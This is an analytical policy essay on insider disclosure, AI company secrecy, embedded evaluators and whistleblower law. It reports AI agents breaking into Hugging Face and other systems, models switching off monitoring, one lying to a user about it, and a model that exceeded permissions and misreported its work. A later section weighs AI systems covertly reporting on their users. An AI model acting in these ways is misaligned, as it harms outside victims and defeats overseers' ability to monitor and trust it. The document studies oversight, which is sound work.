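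The agreements nevertheless give outsiders more than they had in the summer, when METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. Apollo will have six people there for four months. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The company says assessors may ask to meet other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Goodfire's role is closer to that of a consultant, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn.

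Fear of insiders explains little about why OpenAI accepted assessors at all. Altman made his pledge after the Hugging Face hack became notorious and Anthropic made the same offer. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that its president, Greg Brockman, signed on 29 September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He is glad the assessments are happening, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from what it first promised.

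Fear of insiders may explain more about the restrictions. The list of approved staff came six weeks after OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, who both say the company objected to their contact with outside safety groups. Protecting trade secrets is also a plausible motive, and the two motives are hard to separate because the employees who know most about a model's dangers often know its trade secrets too.

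In its agreement with METR, announced in October, Anthropic promised "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories. One is model architectures, which Anthropic said carried a high risk of leaking. Excluding architectures could matter for safety, because a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning people can read. But employees know in advance which subjects they can't discuss, and the restrictions don't stop METR from choosing whom to ask.

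### Tighter access since 2025

OpenAI had been restricting information among its staff well before the leak inquiry. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that only employees admitted to certain projects could discuss them in shared offices. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It had stepped up these measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of developing the model by copying the output of OpenAI's models.

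Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in the summer of 2025, wrote in a published account that he regularly saw company news in the press before managers had announced it to staff. He described OpenAI as very secretive, with separate Slack workspaces and closely guarded financial figures. But OpenAI had also grown very quickly, and a company that grows from a few hundred people to a few thousand would probably share less with its staff even if nobody ever leaked.

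Protection against spies explains these measures at least as well as concealment does. DeepSeek was a competitor, and an employee can report a broken safety promise without taking a model's code out of the building. Protection against spies is also at least as good an explanation for Anthropic's May 2025 rule that nobody can access its model weights without a second person's approval. The rule makes theft harder but doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a test took place.

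The researchers' letter also suggests that safety discussions at OpenAI stayed fairly open until the dismissals. It says staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent experts. Balesni's posts support this, since he was able to share an outsider's proposal with the chief scientist and two dozen colleagues. Meta, by contrast, restricted its safety discussions soon after Frances Haugen's disclosures. The strongest evidence of secrecy at OpenAI concerns what staff may tell evaluators, and there is less evidence of restrictions on what safety staff may tell each other.

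Still, keeping a model's design secret can also mean hiding something about safety. The Information's article, if accurate, revealed both a trade secret and a reason to worry about Astra. OpenAI released the model two days after the article, along with a document acknowledging that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI could hardly have written the document in two days, so it had probably decided before the leak to publish that finding.

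### Agent incidents that outsiders found first

If fear of exposure by insiders disciplined OpenAI, we would expect the company to report its agents' misbehaviour quickly, before an employee could. In 2026, outsiders often reported incidents first. Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The public later learned about incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and websites of US agencies.

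Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI kept at least one of these quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. The three work with whistleblowers or have worked inside a leading AI company, and they are arguing for outside supervision, but Altman conceded the delay, saying "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

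Part of the delay has a more innocent explanation. OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that a later review found other cases, including unauthorised access to an Australian government system in June. When agents misbehave during a test, the only complete record may be a log that nobody has read, so employees may not know about the misbehaviour and can't disclose it.

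California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If managers knew of the signs and did nothing, the threat of disclosure failed to deter them, though it could not have worked if nobody knew. The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed staff warnings about poor supervision of tests, which supports the first possibility, but OpenAI denies taking the risks lightly.

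Some employees apparently kept quiet during the weeks when OpenAI knew about an incident and the public did not. If fifty people knew about each of three such incidents, and each person had a 2% chance of disclosing, any one incident would have a 36% chance of staying secret, and all three would have only about a 5% chance. With a 0.3% chance per person, all three would stay secret 64% of the time. Such silence would suggest that leaders had little to fear from their staff, at least for a few weeks at a time. But these numbers are made up, and employees might have talked if the delay had lasted longer, or told a regulator privately. Many probably expected OpenAI to publish the facts once it had investigated them.

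Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is nearly right for incidents that stay inside a company's own systems, but too strong for those in which agents attack someone else, because the victim also has records.

An earlier case is clearer evidence against deterrence because OpenAI had made a specific promise. In July 2023 it formed a team to work on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and indicated that it had not received the promised share, according to The Hindu's *How the cracks in OpenAI's foundation reignited mistrust in Sam Altman*. OpenAI disbanded the team soon after,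 when it still had more than 25 people.

Every member of the team could have seen that the computers weren't arriving, and they cared more than almost anyone about the reason for the promise. By a simple calculation, a company with so many motivated witnesses should be very careful, but OpenAI had left itself some room by never specifying whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years. Until 2027, the company could say that the rest was still to come. OpenAI lost some respected researchers because of the public exposure, but the exposure didn't restore the computing power.

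### More reporting after exposure

OpenAI has become more open about its agents since the summer. It introduced a framework for publicly reporting cases in which models act against instructions, evade oversight or communicate outside approved channels. ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI* reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unusual activity by its agents, although a notice didn't necessarily mean that agents had broken in. OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring systems. In one, Astra lied to the user about doing so.

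These steps followed exposure, but leaders may have taken them because they expected further exposure. Outside investigators and hacked organisations were combing through their records, so OpenAI could expect them to find more, and it was better for the company to disclose an incident before the victim did. If so, the threat of disclosure deterred OpenAI, but the threat came from victims rather than insiders. The law probably also contributed, since California requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, and Bonta's office was already investigating.

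The lawsuit could work against this openness. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude that whatever they publish about their models' failings will help a prosecutor. OpenAI's spokesperson complains that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", so keeping quiet would not have protected it either. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that disclosure is risky or that silence is, and much will depend on whether the court treats voluntary reports mainly as admissions of fault or as signs of good faith.

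### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to deterrence, because it came before the model's public release. Internal tests had shown that the model exceeded the permissions users gave it and did not reliably report what it had done. The planned release was weeks away, so OpenAI gave up some revenue and perhaps some ground to competitors.

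Employees had seen the test results, so leaders would have had to consider that an employee might publish them after a release. The timing also suggests that the threat of disclosure may have influenced them. The New York Times published its account of ignored safety warnings on 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1. Newspapers usually ask companies for comment before running such a story, so OpenAI's leaders may have known it was coming.

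There are simpler explanations for OpenAI's decision, however. A model that exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work is a bad product, and paying customers would have discovered this within days. After Hugging Face, another accident would have been disastrous for OpenAI with or without a whistleblower. Its leaders may also have thought the model was dangerous. If OpenAI had shelved a model with a flaw that only employees could detect, that would be stronger evidence that the threat of disclosure mattered. But a company would rarely have reason to announce such a decision, so outsiders may never hear about the best cases of deterrence.

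### Whistleblowing policies and a leaked bill

Publishing a whistleblowing policy takes a company little effort and tells employees where to take a concern and what protection to expect. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, after the press had exposed exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was still the only leading developer that had published its full policy. Anthropic has since published one too. By then SB 53 required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on catastrophic risks.

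Exposure therefore explains OpenAI's policy better than conviction does, and the law and campaigning by groups such as Koch's are plausible causes of later policies. Such policies should matter most when an employee has a concern about her own managers. Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive, and the researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Neither step shows how well the company's formal channel works, because Balesni went through personal contacts and the researchers wrote only after they had been dismissed.

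Anthropic's leaders seem to have underestimated the chance that their draft federal bill would leak. The company was promoting the draft privately, so outsiders, whom it could control much less than its own staff, had copies. Leaders who expected a leak would have removed the provisions they couldn't defend in public, but Anthropic's agreed to rewrite part of the bill only after it leaked. Perhaps they thought the provisions were reasonable and were surprised by the reaction. In either case, the threat of a leak had not led them to change the bill.

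### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

Companies can also respond to the threat of exposure by promising less. The most important recent weakening of a commitment is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

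Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without their help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

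These reasons don't include disclosure, but the threat of it could have given the company another reason to drop the old promise. Suppose a pause would cost the company $5bn and 500 people would know that the conditions for it had been met. If each had a 2% chance of disclosing this, somebody almost certainly would. With q at 0.6, exposure would have to cost more than $8bn before the company preferred to pause. Leaders who expected to break the promise and be found out had a strong reason to withdraw it first. SB 53 added another reason, because from January 2026 breaking a pledge could also be illegal.

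There is no direct evidence that either consideration moved Anthropic, but its conduct since then is consistent with the reasons it gave. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down together, as we would expect from someone who thinks pausing is useless unless companies do it together. The company also replaced part of the old promise with additional reporting. If it had mainly feared disclosures by its staff, it would have had less reason to create documents for them to check.

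The revision still makes it harder for an insider to challenge the company. Under the old policy, an employee who knew that safeguards were inadequate could ask why work hadn't stopped. Now she would also need to know how far ahead of its competitors the company is, and whether that lead counts as "significant". Her managers could disagree with her in good faith, and a journalist would have trouble deciding who was right. Even so, outsiders are better off knowing in February that Anthropic might not pause than finding out during a crisis, as they would if a company kept the pledge but intended to ignore it.

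## Whether rules can keep the discipline and limit the secrecy

People who think company leaders respond to the threat of disclosure disagree about whether it must also make them more secretive. Some expect any law that makes staff more willing to speak to give leaders more reason to hide things. Others think leaders hide things mainly because doing so has few consequences for them, and that rules can change this.

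When each person has a 2% chance of disclosing, skipping the test openly costs the invented AI company $60m, while hiding it from all but five people costs $27m, including $10m for the hiding itself (C). Launching early is worth $50m, so the company hides. If a new rule raises C to $40m, hiding costs about $57m, more than the early launch is worth, so the company runs the test. The rule changes the company's decision without making its staff more willing to speak or exposure more damaging.

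A rule like this works only if staff might talk. If each person's chance of disclosing were 1%, the company would skip the test without hiding it, at an expected cost of $33m.

### Records that someone would have to forge

At the moment the company can hide the skipped test by writing nothing down. A law could require it to file a record for every release, listing each test for dangerous abilities, the date, the version of the model and the names of two people who checked the results. To hide a missing test, someone would have to forge an entry and find two people to sign it. Forgery would itself be an offence, so those two people might refuse or ask for a lot of money. The law would make record thinning harder and raise C. It would also raise q, the chance that outsiders believe a disclosure and act on it, because an insider could point officials to an entry to compare with the company's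 logs.

A fine on the company would not be enough by itself. When only five people know, there is about a 6% chance that one of them speaks and outsiders act, so the fine for forgery would have to be about $400m for the company to prefer running the test. California's SB 53 caps its fines at $1m. The rule would have to rely mostly on employees' reluctance to sign something false and on personal penalties for those who do.

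A truthful record can still mislead, because the company could run a quick, weak version of the test and log it. If the law covered only tests that the company had promised, the company could also promise fewer. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, raise the same objection to protecting whistleblowers only when they report a breach of company policy, since companies would then have a reason not to adopt strong policies. A fixed list of required tests would close this gap, but officials would have to update it often.

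The usual complaint about such duties is that they cost too much. If each record took two people a week, fifty releases a year would occupy about two full-time employees. For models that companies use internally, Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access to each model. They also suggest that companies update their benchmark scores after each major internal change, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They think this is unlikely to be too burdensome, because companies already publish such scores when they release a model.

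A duty to report incidents would also make it an offence not to report them. Rivals would have to report too, so an open company would stand out less in lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. In that case, according to ITPro, the attorney general cited 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". Managers could still define "incident" narrowly, or report every minor error by an AI agent so that nobody can accuse them of hiding anything. An office that receives a thousand trivial reports a week may miss a serious one, which would lower q.

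### Witnesses the company did not choose

External evaluators working inside a company are witnesses its leaders did not hire and cannot promote. Suppose such a team is present when the invented company considers skipping the test and hiding this from all but five employees. If the evaluators have a 14% chance of noticing that the results are missing and reporting it, hiding the omission has an expected cost of just over $50m, so the company runs the test. Compartmentalisation and loyalty screening also help the company less, because they work only on its own staff.

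Evaluators who see only the finished model would probably miss a skipped test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has offered the broadest access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data and legally privileged material, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The privilege exception is the most open to abuse, because a company could include a lawyer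 in its frank discussions and then claim they are privileged.

Evaluators with narrower access are much less likely to find something the company hasn't asked them to look at. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Evaluators could do either job well and never learn of it if the company had skipped a cybersecurity test on another model.

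Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. It can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, so an evaluator who hopes to return next year has a reason to soften an awkward finding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Other business ties can also create conflicts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months. That makes displeasing a company less risky for METR, but it still needs the company to give it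 access. A law could require large developers to give an evaluator access and to explain publicly why they had ended an arrangement.

Evaluators' staff may need legal protection too. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal bill covers a developer's employees and contractors, but not evaluators' staff. It proposes extending the protection to anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress had to fix a similar gap in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two senators who wrote that act's whistleblower protections complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company.

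More people with access also means more people for spies to approach. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Six extra people add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, and they can check whether a test took place without copying the model's weights. The risk would be greater if a dozen small evaluators each kept confidential results on their own computers.

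### Making it safer to speak

Rewards, legal protection and anonymity raise p, the chance that each insider speaks, but a higher p may not be enough by itself. If rewards doubled p from 2% to 4%, hiding the skipped test would cost only $43m, and the company would still hide it.

The organisation retaliated in at least 57% of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in at least 43%. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. These people spoke anyway, so those who stayed silent probably had doubts at least as strong.

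Money helped to motivate 27% of the whistleblowers, although only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. A reward is usually a share of the penalty, and AI penalties are small. If California paid insiders 10% to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, an insider could earn at most $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2m of equity when he left OpenAI. Beri and Baker recommend penalties large enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law, and probably a larger share for the insider if penalties stay low. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an insider and a company could break the law together and split the difference.

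Rewards also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that false tips weaken deterrence only if they often succeed, but staff still have to sort them. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small.

Legal protection has to cover cases where the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. A company could avoid this presumption by waiting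 until the 90 days had passed, and an employee about to be fired for poor work could file a report to gain protection. Gitau and colleagues also propose explicit protection for equity and visas, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5bn in revenue, that is up to $50m per violation, compared with $10,000 in California. Even with these rules, a manager could give the next sensitive project to someone less likely to object.

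Anonymity can also protect an insider from this. Only four of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought it. That number probably understates its appeal, because the sample came from lists of famous cases and anonymous people seldom become famous. All four got anonymity, but two later lost it. When only five people know about a skipped test, leaders can guess who talked even if officials never reveal the name.

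### Visits that hide who spoke

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to hide the reporter among colleagues who have nothing to report. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is about how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. A company would regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building controlled by the inspectors, where each person could talk to the inspectors in private. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit could not give anyone away. Visitors could also read some of their employer's official declarations on a supervised computer, whose screen neither the company's representative nor the inspectors' could see.

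If employees read the declarations, compartmentalisation would be less effective, because an employee can recognise a false statement without knowing what it hides. Suppose the invented company declares that it tested the final version of its model on 3 June. An engineer who knows that training finished on 10 June would recognise that the declaration was false, even if she had never heard about the skipped test. If ten such employees each had a 2% chance of noticing and reporting a mismatch, fifteen people could expose the company instead of five, and the cost of hiding the skipped test would rise from $27m to $57m.

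The visits would take little working time. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 1,000 people each made two half-day visits a year, the company would lose the work of about four full-time employees.

A company might send only its most loyal staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check the staff list against published papers and social media, and note that any employee who attended could reveal the deception. But they are unsure whether the scheme would work against a company that made a major effort to divide up information and choose loyal people. The scheme would also fail if the declarations were vague, since nobody can contradict a statement that the company "conducted appropriate testing". The visits would work much better if companies also had to record dates and versions.

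### Saying only what officials need

Companies object that laws protecting insiders put their trade secrets at risk. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company steal a rival's secrets by hiring its staff.

Lawmakers can answer most of this objection by protecting only disclosures of information that officials need. The insider at the invented company need only report that no test results exist for a particular release. Baker and colleagues propose that the company and the inspectors agree in advance on what a report may contain. It could include a general description of the violation and enough detail to investigate it, but no copies of models, data or code. LawAI suggests that a law could protect only reports to a government office equipped to keep them secure. Employees would then face less legal risk, which would raise p, and managers would have a weaker excuse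 for compartmentalising information about safety tests.

But a report with so little detail may be hard to believe. If officials acted on 30% of such reports instead of 60%, the expected loss with twenty witnesses would fall from $60m to $30m, and the company would skip the test even if it couldn't hide the omission. Officials would need the power to demand the record for that release to check her claim. The office might also ignore her. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious, though this would bring back some of the risk to trade secrets.

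### Publishing what happens to complaints

Companies could also publish how many concerns their staff raised internally each year, how long each took to resolve and what changed as a result. Many insiders stay quiet because they expect nothing to happen, so evidence that complaints lead to changes could raise p. The figures might also reveal loyalty screening. If staff raised forty safety concerns one year and three the next, the board would have good reason to ask why.

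If readers treat a high number of complaints as a bad sign, however, managers will try to lower it, perhaps by encouraging staff to raise concerns informally. Small numbers can also identify people, since colleagues could infer a lot about who made a complaint from an entry such as "one complaint about cybersecurity testing, upheld". An anonymous staff survey like the one AIWI has designed would help readers tell whether a low number means that staff are contented or afraid to complain. Even with accurate figures, the invented company could hide its skipped test from all but five people, so this proposal would probably change conduct least.

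### When AI systems are the witnesses

If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will be left to visit inspectors or claim rewards. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes instructing AI systems that do other jobs inside a company to report misconduct they come across. In one example, an AI system reads earlier conversations in which a user asked it to leave a failed evaluation out of an incident report, soften a document about a model's dangerous behaviour, and prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradicted the company's own data. Under the proposed instructions, the system would finish its current task, say nothing to the user and save the evidence where reviewers could find it.

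If only two employees would notice the skipped test, the invented company expects to lose $7m by skipping it. Its AI systems would need about a 25% chance of reporting the missing test to change the leaders' minds. A thousand copies of the same system would not be independent witnesses, because they follow the same instructions and would probably make the same judgement. Leaders could also silence all of them by editing one instruction, though Baker and colleagues point out that whoever made the edit could become a whistleblower.

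False alarms may be a bigger problem with automated systems than with people. Suppose a system checks 10,000 changes to the company's code, of which five are improper. If it catches four of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers receive about 100 false reports along with the four true ones. They may stop reading carefully, which would lower q.

Companies have little reason to adopt such a system voluntarily. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 calls whistleblowing by the model unintended, and advises against giving such models powerful tools where they might see evidence of serious wrongdoing. There is also a safety risk, because a system that investigates its own user may need a private workspace and reasoning that the user can't see, and a misaligned system could use both to scheme. The post recommends giving the company's monitors access to both. That is sensible after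 a year in which OpenAI's models switched off monitoring, but it leaves the company in control of what happens to a report about its own leaders.

### How much each change would have to achieve

The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the company hiding its skipped test would choose to run it.

| What changes | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the hiding itself (C) | $10m | $33m |
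| Number of people who have to know (n) | 5 | 13 |
| Each person's chance of disclosing (p) | 2% | 4.9% |
| Chance that outsiders act on a disclosure (q) | 0.6 | Not possible |
| Loss from exposure (L) | $300m | Nearly $700m |
| Chance that evaluators find and report the missing test | 0% | 14% |

Raising q alone can't make the company run the test, because hiding would cost only $39m even if outsiders acted on every disclosure. Combining smaller increases in C, p and q can be enough. If C rises to $25m, p to 3% and q to 0.7, hiding costs $55m and the company runs the test.

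The order of the changes also matters. Making reluctant staff somewhat more willing to speak can lead a company to start hiding, unless a rule on records has already made hiding expensive. The federal bill would mainly raise p. SB 53 already requires some reporting, but its maximum fine of $1m probably raises C by far less than the $23m required in the invented company's case.
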